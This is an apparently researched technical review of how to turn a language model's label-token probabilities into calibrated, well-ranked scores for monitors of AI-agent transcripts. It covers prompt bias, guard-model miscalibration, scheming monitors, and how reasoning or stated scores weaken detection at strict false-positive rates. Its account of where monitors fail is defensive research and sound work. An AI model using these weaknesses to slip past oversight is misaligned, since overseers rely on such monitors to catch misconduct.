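Zhao and colleagues measure a prompt's bias and then correct for it. They keep the instructions and examples, replace the item with a content-free string such as "N/A", and read the label probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, when an unbiased model would have given 50%. To correct the scores for a real item, they divide each label's probability by the probability that label received for the content-free string.

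For a monitor, let $s$ be a transcript's normalised score and $c$ the score of the content-free input. The corrected score is

$$s'=\frac{s/c}{s/c+(1-s)/(1-c)}$$

If the content-free input scores 0.30 and the transcript scores 0.40, dividing the transcript's probabilities by the content-free ones gives 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for " Yes" and 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for " No". The corrected score is 1.33/(1.33 + 0.86), or about 0.61. It is above 0.5 because the transcript scored higher than the content-free input.

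The same correction is simpler in log-odds. If $d$ is the transcript's log-odds and $d_0$ those of the content-free input, then

$$d'=d-d_0$$

In the example, $d$ is −0.41 and $d_0$ is −0.85, so $d'$ is 0.44. With a fixed prompt, the correction adds the same 0.85 to every transcript's score, so it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues report that contextual calibration raises accuracy by up to 30 percentage points when the model's answer is the label with the highest probability, which with two labels means a threshold of 0.5. For example, the smaller GPT-3's average accuracy on film reviews with four examples rose from 59.1% to 79.9%. In another case, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive, but raising the threshold to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy without calibration. An operator who already sets the threshold on labelled transcripts would gain nothing from contextual calibration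 while the prompt stays fixed.

Subtracting the log-odds of a content-free input from each transcript's log-odds can improve the ranking when prompts vary, for example if a monitor picks different examples for different kinds of agent. Suppose the content-free input has log-odds of +1 with one prompt and −1 with another. A transcript that gets +0.8 with the first prompt ranks above one that gets +0.2 with the second. After the subtraction they have −0.2 and +1.2, so the order is reversed.

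The correction also matters when people read the scores as probabilities, but it doesn't make them calibrated in the usual sense. Zhao and colleagues say they use "calibrate" in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale. Their method assumes that an input without evidence should score 0.5. If only one transcript in a thousand is bad, 0.5 is far too high, and a corrected score of 0.61 doesn't mean a 61% chance of misconduct.

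The choice of content-free input affects the result. With one example in the prompt, accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% when the input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man." Averaging over several inputs also worked well. For a monitor, a log entry that says "N/A" in place of the transcript might itself look suspicious. It is also much shorter than a real transcript, so the worked examples end up much closer to the verdict. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the task's own texts and averages over several samples. This keeps the vocabulary and length realistic, although a jumble of words such as "password" and "delete" may not be neutral either.

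### Batch calibration

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimate the bias from real inputs. They average the model's log-probabilities for each label over a batch of unlabelled items and subtract the averages. With two labels, this amounts to subtracting the average log-odds of the batch:

$$d'_i=d_i-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}d_j$$

About ten unlabelled items were enough for good results. The table shows some accuracies for PaLM 2-S, a Google model, when given one worked example per class. It is unclear whether this model was a base model.

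| Test | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.6% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 81.2% | 56.9% | 82.5% |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 50.7% | 50.6% | 61.1% |
| Mean of 13 tests | 66.2% | 62.4% | 74.4% |

Contextual calibration badly hurt performance on QNLI. Zhou and colleagues explain that when both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, so the supposedly neutral input biases the model toward predicting that the sentence answers the question. Monitors that compare an agent's instructions with its actions could have the same problem, because identical placeholders would make the agent appear to have followed its instructions exactly.

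Batch calibration treats the batch's average score as bias, but in a monitor's traffic the average is low mainly because most transcripts are harmless. If the average log-odds are −4, the correction adds 4 to every transcript's log-odds. A typical harmless transcript then gets a score of 0.5, so the scores no longer make sense as probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a running version that updates the average as new items arrive. The running version could be harmful with a fixed threshold, because a surge of bad transcripts would raise the average and so lower every score. It would be safer to calculate the average once, on a fixed reference set, and use it only to compare prompts.

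*RBCorr* (2026) refines these corrections, estimating the bias from sets of 100 items. It reports less bias and equal or higher accuracy for every model and dataset tested, and says the method is especially effective for smaller models. These corrections improve the choice of label, so a monitor with one prompt and a well-chosen threshold may not need them.

### Sensitivity in newer models

GPT-3 is an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the prompt. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions whose options were labelled in different styles, such as "B" or "II". Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten cases, but it narrowed the gap between the best and worst label styles in only five. Replacing a base model with a post-trained one therefore wouldn't reliably remove this source of variation.

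Another test, in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), separated the label from its content by reassigning the labels of answer options for 18 models. The models kept the same answer content in 57% of 43,182 paired choices, kept the same label in 19%, and changed both in the remaining 24%. These figures pool all the models, so they don't show how base models in particular behave.

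The order of the labels in a prompt can also bias the score. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), whose tests include the base version of Qwen3 8B, measures a separate content-free correction for each order. A monitor that reverses its list of labels would also need to have its correction measured again.

Operators can measure how much wording affects their own monitor by scoring a few hundred transcripts with several equivalent prompts. This would adapt a method from Cox and colleagues, who divide the variation in a model's answers into a part that comes from paraphrasing the question and a part that remains when the wording is fixed. If the log-odds for a single transcript vary across prompts nearly as much as log-odds vary across transcripts, the ranking from any one prompt is unreliable. Averaging each transcript's log-odds over the prompts could then improve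 the ranking.

### The transcript as part of the prompt

The transcript is also part of the text that the model continues, so it can move the score for reasons unrelated to whether the agent did anything wrong. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 four factual questions with answers and then asked a fifth, the model repeated one of the four answers 50.2% of the time, although this was correct only 24.7% of the time. It also repeated later answers more often than earlier ones. A transcript full of lines such as "Errors found? No" might pull the verdict towards " No", especially since the transcript is closer to the verdict than the worked examples are.

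A content-free input can't show how label words in the transcript shift the score, because it doesn't contain the transcript. The shift also varies between transcripts, so it can change their ranking. An operator can check for it by adding harmless lines that contain the label words to some test transcripts and measuring how far the log-odds move. Putting clear markers around the transcript and restating the question after it may reduce the shift, but this also needs testing.

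### When to set the threshold again

A threshold is valid only for the model, prompt and set of labels for which the operator chose it. If the log-odds of benign transcripts follow a normal distribution with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 3, a threshold of 4.27 flags 0.1% of them. If reordering the examples then adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags 0.29%. Reviewers have almost three times as many false alarms to read, even though the monitor ranks transcripts as well as before.

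Small changes, such as a new worked example, a different heading or an updated version of the model, can shift the scores. The operator can check for this by rescoring a fixed set of transcripts after every change. If all the log-odds shift by the same amount, the operator can move the threshold by that amount. If some shift more than others, the ranking may have changed, and the operator has to choose a new threshold using labelled transcripts.

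## Base models as judges of harmful text and conduct

Only a few studies have used the label-token probabilities of base models to judge harm, and the main ones date from 2021 and 2022. In these, large pretrained models could often recognise toxic text or pick the less harmful of two replies. Their calibration looked good in one study and very poor in another. The alternative is to train a guard model on labelled examples of harm, but guard models also have calibration problems.

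### Yes-or-no questions about toxicity

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) asked pretrained models whether a text had an undesirable quality, such as containing a threat. The prompt gave the text in quotation marks, followed by "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?" and "Answer:". The score was the normalised probability of "Yes".

Schick and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of T5, the larger with 11 billion. The GPT-2 models are base models. T5 is only a close relative, because it learned to fill in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next token. They chose a T5 release that had only been pretrained, because the earlier public versions had also been trained on many specific tasks.

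The test texts were sentences that GPT-2 had generated. Perspective API, an automated service that scores comments, rated them for six qualities, including toxicity, profanity and threats. For each quality, Schick and colleagues took the 10,000 sentences rated most likely to have it and the 10,000 rated least likely. A sentence counted as having the quality if Perspective gave it a probability above 50%.

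The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any of the six qualities. The largest reached an average accuracy of 72.7%, and its scores correlated with Perspective's at 0.51. The larger T5 reached an average accuracy of 87.3% and a correlation of 0.74. Perspective is an imperfect standard, since its toxicity scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.65 on a small sample.

Neither measure tests calibration. Schick and colleagues fitted each model's threshold on 2,000 labelled examples, so halving all of a model's scores would change neither its accuracy nor its correlation with Perspective's scores. The test also left out sentences in the middle of Perspective's range, where a graded score would be most useful. Even on these relatively clear cases, T5 made many errors for a monitor. If half the sentences were toxic and errors were equally common among toxic and harmless sentences,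 it flagged about one harmless sentence in eight.

Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" in the prompt made little difference, but removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" severely reduced the accuracy of almost all the models. When the prompt asked about "toxic language" without defining the term, the smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones did reasonably well.

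Base models may be able to recognise toxic text because their training data contains so much of it. *OPT* (2022), which introduced a 175-billion-parameter base model, suggests that unmoderated social media posts in the training data made the model more likely both to generate toxic text and to detect it. If so, filtering such posts out of the training data could also make a base model worse at detecting toxic text.

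A broader evaluation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), gave much less favourable results on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Most of the many models tested had an accuracy barely above 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and all had an ECE of at least 0.40. If this error was overconfidence, a model that was right half the time was about 90% sure on average. The models included base models such as GPT-J, so pretraining alone did not guarantee calibration on this task. All the models are now old, and larger or newer base models might do better.

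### Lettered options as labels for harm

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used token probabilities to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels of harm. For each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the assistant wrote two responses. A separate feedback model then read the conversation, a principle for choosing the less harmful response, and the two responses as options (A) and (B), followed by "The answer is:". The normalised probabilities of the two letters became training targets for a preference model, which later supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

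In the main version of the method, the feedback model was a base model prompted with a few solved examples. Bai and colleagues also tried a version in which the feedback model reasoned in writing before answering. For that they used an RLHF model trained to be helpful, because it usually wrote better reasoning.

Bai et al. (2022) tested the calibration of the 52-billion-parameter feedback model in "Constitutional AI" on comparison questions they had written about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and described its probabilities as "reasonably well-calibrated". This is the most direct evidence that a base model's label tokens can be calibrated on judgements of harm. They plotted the calibration but reported no expected calibration error (ECE), so the result is hard to compare with those from exams.

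Using the probabilities as training targets also gave much better results than rounding them to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Another possible reason is that rounded targets are too extreme, however well calibrated the original probabilities are. Their experiments with written reasoning somewhat support this second explanation.

The reasoning usually included a verdict on which option was better, so the model only had to repeat that verdict, and the probability of the option's letter was close to 1. Such a probability doesn't reflect how often the verdicts are right. Bai and colleagues found that limiting the targets to between 20% and 80% improved results slightly, and that limiting them to between 40% and 60% improved them further. Without a limit, the final assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

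The limit may have helped by shrinking the differences in reward between responses, which left the assistant less to gain from extreme ones. Preference models usually apply the logistic function to the difference between two responses' rewards to get the probability that one is preferred. A target of 0.99 therefore requires a difference of 4.6, while a target of 0.6 requires only 0.4. However, the limit didn't make the targets calibrated, because it moved nearly all of them to 0.4 or 0.6 and so removed any information about which verdicts were doubtful.

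Because the version with reasoning also used a post-trained model, these results can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of post-training.

A preference between two responses also doesn't show how bad either one is, which is what a monitor has to judge for a single transcript. Two equally harmless responses should each get a probability of 0.5, and so should two equally dangerous ones. Good calibration on comparisons may therefore not carry over to monitoring.

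### Judging a single conversation

In a test closer to monitoring, Bai and colleagues also asked models with no task-specific training or human feedback whether an assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in each of 254 conversations. Adding solved examples or written reasoning significantly improved accuracy. They did not report calibration for this test.

The conversations were again clear cases, because Bai and colleagues kept only those that two people had both given the lowest harm score or both given the highest. A base model could do well on these and still give poor scores to conversations on which reviewers disagree. The test was difficult in another way, because the human in each conversation was usually trying to provoke the assistant. The model had to recognize a polite refusal as ethical despite the ugly request before it.

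Bai and colleagues also compared the pretrained models with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements, using 438 comparison questions. From the trend with size, they expected pretrained models to become competitive only above 52 billion parameters. Training on human judgements therefore seems to have improved discrimination at the sizes they tested. But they warn that preference models' scores become less calibrated at higher values, which could matter for a monitor because it flags the transcripts at one end of its scale.

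### Guard models outside their training data

Developers usually train guard models with log loss to predict a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", so a guard should be calibrated on text like its training data. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on public datasets. They computed normalised scores from the label tokens, as one would with a base model. Some guards judge both prompts and responses, while others judge only responses.

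| Guard model | Prompts: mean ECE | Prompts: range over 7 datasets | Responses: mean ECE | Responses: range over 4 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.285 | 0.090–0.681 | 0.227 | 0.142–0.291 |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.122–0.347 | 0.232 | 0.128–0.299 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.076–0.334 | 0.240 | 0.111–0.323 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 0.227 | 0.080–0.505 | 0.261 | 0.181–0.309 |
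| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 0.220 | 0.082–0.594 | 0.194 | 0.152–0.256 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.044–0.338 | 0.188 | 0.128–0.233 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 0.280 | 0.151–0.525 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 0.178 | 0.131–0.256 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 0.114 | 0.077–0.177 |

Every guard's mean ECE is above 0.1, and ECE varies widely across datasets. Llama-Guard's ECE was 0.090 on one dataset and 0.681 on another, so an operator who tested it only on the first would not have known how poorly calibrated it was on the second. Most of the guards Liu and colleagues examined in detail gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, which suggests overconfidence.

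Some of this error may come from the datasets. Each defines unsafe content differently, so a guard that applied its developer's policy perfectly could still seem miscalibrated under another definition. The share of harmful cases also varies between datasets. Operators face both problems, since their policy and traffic will differ from those the guard was trained on.

Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. On responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, Llama-Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.058 when the response came from Qwen and 0.394 when it came from Zephyr. Chance may explain part of the difference, because some of these sets of responses are probably small. Two of the guards had an F1 of exactly 100% on Qwen's responses, which is more likely in a small set. Even so, operators should remeasure a monitor's calibration when the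 monitored system changes.

Overconfidence can't explain all of the guards' calibration error. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 0.349. With that F1, at most 13.4% of its verdicts can be wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 0.215 of the ECE must come from WildGuard being right more often than its confidence implied. A temperature chosen to lower its confidence on other data would increase this part of the error.

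Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest, one of the seven prompt datasets. On the other six, the mean ECE of the guards that judge prompts was 0.220 before temperature scaling and 0.221 after. Temperature scaling helped somewhat more on responses, where the mean ECE of all nine guards fell from 0.213 to 0.198. Contextual calibration, with a single space as the neutral input, lowered the mean ECE on prompts for five of the six guards. On responses, it raised MD-Judge's mean ECE from 0.114 to 0.333.

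Another experiment found that guard models may judge the user's request when asked to judge the assistant's response. Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a single space and asked Llama-Guard 3 whether the response was safe. The average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after harmless requests and 16.4% after harmful ones. A monitor with this flaw could flag an agent for what a user asked it to do.

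Label words in the text also moved the scores. Llama-Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 90.5% when the user's message was a single space, but only 53.1% when it was just the word "unsafe". Training on labelled harm had evidently not removed this sensitivity, and base models may share it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guards' scores also change when someone paraphrases a text without changing its meaning, and that smaller guards are less consistent. The paper's remedy, training guards to score paraphrases alike, also improved calibration.

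These studies show that guard models can be badly calibrated outside their training data. Liu and colleagues didn't test base models on the same datasets, so the studies don't show whether base models would do better there.

### Untuned models that papers call "base"

Training a model for a specific task often makes it a better judge of harm. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on hate-speech tasks and found that it clearly outperformed the "base model" it started from. But that model may already have been trained as an assistant. If it was only pretrained, the prompt put it at a disadvantage by giving instructions without examples. The test also compared written answers, so it doesn't show how well either model's token probabilities ranked the texts.

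In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to monitor AI agents for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that nobody authorised. The monitors explained and scored the agents' actions. The untuned models discriminated less well than the fine-tuned ones at low false-positive rates, and supervised fine-tuning gave most of the improvement. The researchers called the untuned models "base", but Alibaba uses the names Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B for post-trained models and adds "-Base" to the names of pretrained ones. The untuned models were therefore almost certainly assistants with no training in monitoring, so the result doesn't show how well a pretrained model would do.

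### Scoring the text under each label

A model can also judge a text without predicting a verdict. *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (2022) compares how probable a text is after a prompt describing toxic language and after one describing harmless language. Base models suit this method because they are trained to assign probabilities to text. An operator could compare the probabilities of a transcript's tokens under the heading "Transcripts that reviewers flagged" with their probabilities under "Transcripts that reviewers cleared".

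Bayes' rule turns this comparison into the log-odds that a transcript $x$ is bad:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid\text{bad})}{P(x\mid\text{benign})}+\log\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{benign})}$$

The last term contains the base rate, so the operator can set it directly. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, the term is −6.9. With a yes-or-no question, the score includes the model's implicit base rate, which the operator cannot see.

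Small errors add up over a long transcript. Suppose the first heading makes token log-probabilities too high by an average of 0.02. Over 300 tokens this adds 6 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of misconduct by about 400. Because the error would grow with transcript length, long benign transcripts could rank above short bad ones.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard called LLaDA-Guard to score text this way. They fine-tuned a masked-diffusion model on 40,000 labelled examples and tested it on seven benchmarks it had not trained on. It had an ECE of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, which predicts a verdict in the usual way. LLaDA-Guard also had the best average F1 of the guards they tested.

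One example of the difference is a request for a fictional person's credit card details, shown to each guard a little at a time. The ordinary guards became highly confident as soon as "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase could reverse their verdict. This example covers only three versions of one prompt. The two guards also differ in their starting model and training data, so the lower ECE may have other causes. LLaDA-Guard started from an instruction-tuned model, so its results are not evidence about base models.

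### Graded uncertainty and understanding of the policy

None of these studies compares a base model with its own post-trained version on both calibration and discrimination when judging harm. Bai and colleagues come closest. They compared how accurately pretrained and RLHF models chose the better response, but plotted calibration only for the labels they used in training. The studies also leave open how the two kinds of model compare on deception or on long records of an agent's actions.

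The case for using a base model is that its probabilities may still reflect degrees of doubt. The calibration of Anthropic's feedback model supports this, as does Tan and colleagues' finding that every post-training method in OLMo 2 harmed calibration on factual questions. But the poor results on CivilComments show that base models can be badly miscalibrated about harm. Anthropic's model may have done better because of its size, because Bai and colleagues used clearer questions, or because comparing two responses is an easier task.

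A post-trained model may understand the task and the policy better than a base model. Suppose the policy lets an agent delete temporary files but not backups. A base model may respond mainly to the word "delete", because deletion often comes up in reports of misconduct. A model trained to follow instructions is more likely to apply the distinction and so rank the transcripts better. The instruction-tuned diffusion models in Kumar's tests usually had a similar advantage over their base versions.

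To compare the base and post-trained models fairly, researchers would give both the same transcripts in the same plain prompt, and also test the post-trained model with its chat template. Several reviewers would judge each transcript, so that the test could include cases on which they disagree. The researchers would measure AUROC and ECE, then fit a temperature and a shift to each model on separate labelled transcripts and measure ECE again. This would show whether the base model has any advantage that rescaling can't give the post-trained one.

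An operator with labelled transcripts can also fine-tune a base model without preference training. The labels should preserve disagreement among reviewers. If six of ten reviewers flag a transcript, the training target for " Yes" can be 0.6. Training only on transcripts where all reviewers agree would give the model no examples of justified doubt and could make it overconfident on borderline ones.

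## Token scores compared with stated scores and with reasoning first

With the label-token method, the model gives its score before it has written anything about the transcript. An operator could instead ask the model to write out a number (a stated score), or let it reason in writing first and then read the label-token probabilities. Reasoning often makes verdicts more accurate, and a stated score works with any chat interface. But both methods can lose the fine differences between the most suspicious transcripts, and a monitor needs those differences when it may flag only 1% of benign transcripts.

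### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two yes-or-no tasks. In safety detection, which used nine datasets, a model judged whether a user's prompt or an assistant's response was unsafe. In hallucination detection, which used six, it judged whether an answer contradicted or went beyond its source document.

To get a token score, they ended the prompt with an unfinished line of JSON (a structured data format) that stopped where the verdict belongs. They then normalised the probabilities of the two labels, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe". In the reasoning condition, the model wrote its reasoning before the unfinished line. For models that reason by default, an empty thinking block turned the reasoning off.

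The main measure was the true-positive rate (TPR) on each dataset at a false-positive rate (FPR) of at most 1%. Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, for a verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the model's average TPR on the safety datasets, with token scores and stated scores both taken from that prompt.

| QwQ-32B, TPR at 1% FPR | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
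|---|---|---|
| Token score | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated score | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Token scores without reasoning detected about twice as many unsafe cases as the next best method. With a simpler prompt that left out the request for a stated confidence, the token score's true positive rate was 31.7% without reasoning and 8.1% after reasoning.

Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern in an eight-billion-parameter classifier that they had fine-tuned on safety labels and written reasoning. Its TPR was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 19.8% without reasoning and 3.7% with it. But its accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 was higher with reasoning (80.6% against 76.9%), so someone who compared only accuracies would choose the worse method for monitoring that allows few false positives.

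All eight models tested without fine-tuning also had a lower average TPR on the safety data when they reasoned. The loss ranged from about 2 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to 24 for QwQ-32B and K2-Think.

On the safety data, the three reasoning models also had a slightly lower AUROC after reasoning, meaning their overall ranking was worse. In hallucination detection, reasoning improved QwQ-32B's overall ranking, raising its AUROC from 0.889 to 0.921, but made the ranking worse at the top, where TPR at 1% FPR fell from 51.8% to 39.2%.

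None of these tests compares a base model with its post-trained version. Chegini and colleagues call Llama-3-8B a "base model" because they fine-tuned it, but they don't say whether they started from Meta's pretrained or instruction-tuned release. The tests show how the scoring method matters for a given model, but not whether an operator should choose a base or post-trained model.

### How reasoning pushes errors to the top

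When the fine-tuned classifier reasoned first, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without reasoning, many more were between 0.3 and 0.7. The shift toward extreme scores does harm only because wrong verdicts end up as extreme as right ones.

Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the label probabilities at that point. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. Averaged over many false positives, it also rose steadily towards 100%. Part of this rise comes from selecting false positives, which by definition end above 50%, but the selection doesn't explain why they ended so close to 100%.

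A likely reason is that the model predicts the label from text that already includes its own conclusion. Suppose a model's reasoning would call one transcript unsafe in 30% of attempts and another in 80%. A graded score would rank the second higher. But each attempt reaches only one conclusion, and the label mostly repeats it, as Bai and colleagues saw when their feedback model reasoned before choosing a letter. The first transcript would therefore score near 1 in 30% of attempts, and the second would do so in 80%. A base model would probably behave the same way, since it also predicts the label from the preceding text, but these experiments don't test that.

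The size of the loss depends on how many benign cases reach the top. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 flags a share $F$ of benign cases and a share $R$ of bad ones, and the scores within the flagged group are in random order. To reach a smaller FPR of $\alpha$, the operator has to keep a fraction $\alpha/F$ of the flags, which leaves a TPR of

$$T(\alpha)=R\,\frac{\alpha}{F}$$

The table compares this formula with QwQ-32B's results under the plain prompt. CovidQA is a hallucination dataset and the others are safety datasets.

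| Dataset | FPR at 0.5, after reasoning | TPR at 0.5, after reasoning | TPR at 1% FPR if flags were in random order | Measured TPR at 1% FPR, after reasoning | Measured TPR at 1% FPR, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 17.3% | 81.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 20.8% |
| HarmBench | 20.1% | 92.7% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 24.9% |
| WildGuard (prompts) | 13.7% | 87.7% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 51.6% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 90.9% | 8.5% | 19.3% | 49.7% |
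| CovidQA | 2.4% | 92.0% | 38.3% | 70.6% | 26.6% |

On BeaverTails and the WildGuard prompts, the scores after reasoning ranked the flagged cases little better than random. On HarmBench they did worse than random, with benign cases over-represented at the very top. The ranking was better on ToxicChat, but still much worse than without reasoning.

CovidQA is the exception. Reasoning raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6% there, because the model made so few false positives that its default threshold already gave an FPR close to 1%. Ranking its flags at random would still have given a TPR of 38%. K2-Think and a distilled 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed similar gains on CovidQA. Reasoning can therefore help at a strict threshold if it removes nearly all the false positives, rather than just most of them.

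Averaging the token scores from before and after reasoning often combined their strengths. On CovidQA, the average reached a TPR of 79.2%, better than either score alone, possibly because many cases have almost the same score after reasoning, so the score from before reasoning determines their order. The benefit was less reliable on the safety data. For three of the five ordinary language models, averaging raised the TPR by at most 1.3 points over the score from before reasoning, and for the other two it lowered it by 1.7 and 3.1 points.

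Chegini and colleagues also told the models to answer "Unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. With reasoning, requiring 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's TPR on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. The scores without reasoning were still better overall.

### Stated scores and missing thresholds

Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's stated scores had a TPR of exactly zero on five of the nine safety datasets. Its stated and token scores still ranked the cases similarly, with an average Spearman correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it.

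Chegini and colleagues suggest that the zeros arise because stated scores take only a few values. Suppose a model's highest stated score is 95, and it gives this score to 3% of benign transcripts and 60% of bad ones. A threshold of 95 has an FPR of 3%, which is above the 1% limit, and any higher threshold flags nothing. The TPR at 1% FPR is therefore zero, even though the model gives most bad transcripts its highest score.

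An operator could flag a random third of the transcripts that score 95, which would give an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 20%. The reported zeros therefore understate the information in the stated scores. But random selection is a poor way to choose transcripts for review, and a token score can often rank the tied transcripts by evidence.

Another limitation of the high correlation is that it covers the whole ranking, so the order within the top 1% hardly affects it. A model can reach 0.86 by agreeing on which cases are clearly safe, doubtful or clearly unsafe. For the same reason, a high correlation between a monitor's scores and human judgements is a poor guide to the monitor's recall at a strict threshold.

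### Ties and expected ratings

Using the expected rating instead of the most likely one avoids ties, even on a scale with few levels. Kwok and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a successful and a failed attempt at a coding task, its most likely ratings were tied 26.7% of the time. Averaging the most likely ratings from 16 runs reduced ties to 5.5%. The expected rating from a single run produced no ties and was about as accurate as that average.

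In one example, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In one attempt, the agent compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. In the other, it tested the new query only on a database it had made. Kwok and colleagues had the model rate the pair 100 times.

| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
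| Likeliest rating, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected rating, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected rating, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Settling the 88 ties by coin toss would put the correct attempt first in 56 runs on average. The expected rating on the same scale did so in 69, so the probabilities held some information. But it also put the failed attempt first in 31 runs, which the likeliest rating never did. Because a finer score always produces an order, part of that order can be noise.

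In these tests the model analysed the attempts in writing before it rated them, yet its ratings stayed informative. The rating scale may be part of the reason. Gemini wrote that the better attempt was "slightly cleaner", and a slight preference like this can shift some probability from one rating to the next. When the only options are "Safe" and "Unsafe", a written conclusion tends to move nearly all the probability to one of them. However, these results come from a post-trained model. They also don't show how expected ratings perform at an FPR of 1%, because Kwok and colleagues measured how often the better of two attempts scored higher.

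### Evidence in favour of stated confidence

An influential earlier study, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), favoured stated scores. It tested five RLHF models on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. Asking for an answer and a probability together usually gave better calibration than using the model's own probabilities. For GPT-4 on trivia, ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024.

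Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, often improved calibration further. With four guesses, ChatGPT's ECE on science questions was 0.065, compared with 0.234 for a single guess and 0.256 for the model's probabilities. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. A monitor's prompt could ask for an innocent explanation and a guilty one before the score, although these studies did not test that. Reasoning step by step before answering did not improve the calibration of the stated confidence.

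The study gives limited evidence about token scores because most of the models did not reveal their token probabilities. Tian and colleagues instead asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer. This estimate has steps of 0.1, much coarser than a real token probability, though doubling the number of samples for ChatGPT didn't noticeably improve its calibration. Stated scores also did not consistently improve ranking, measured by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. On science questions, switching to stated scores raised the area from 0.820 to 0.843 for GPT-4 but lowered it from 0.786 to 0.663 for Claude 1.

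Results from 2026 contradict part of this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read P(True) from their models and also asked them to state a percentage for each answer option. P(True) had the lower ECE for all six base models and all six post-trained ones, with or without the chat template. The mean ECE of the stated percentages was 0.393 for the base models, about four times that of P(True), and 0.608 for the post-trained models with the template, about twice that of P(True).

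The two studies tested different judgements, which may explain much of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer a model thought best, and strong models usually get trivia right, so a habit of stating high numbers did little harm. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, three-quarters of which were wrong, so the same habit did more harm. Monitoring is closer to the second test, because the model judges text that it didn't choose and most cases should get a low score. The open-weight models in the 2026 study may also be worse than GPT-4 at stating their confidence. Tian and colleagues found the least consistent improvement in the only open-weight model they tested, Llama 2 70B Chat.

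For base models, the evidence favours token scores more clearly. Besides the large gap in ECE, base models often have trouble producing a number at all. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five base models for an answer and a probability. They could use the output for 93% and 97% of the questions with two Qwen models, but for only 37% with Mistral-7B, 16% with Llama-3-8B and 12% with Ministral-3-8B. Most of the unusable outputs didn't follow the requested format.

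### How the prompt decides the comparison

Kim and Kang mainly wanted to know why studies disagree about which score is better. They asked five instruction-tuned models questions from four datasets, 20 combinations in all, and had them give a best guess with a probability. They then measured the token probability of each answer while changing only the text before it, so the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness stayed fixed.

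| Average over 20 combinations | Mean score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated score | – | 0.702 |

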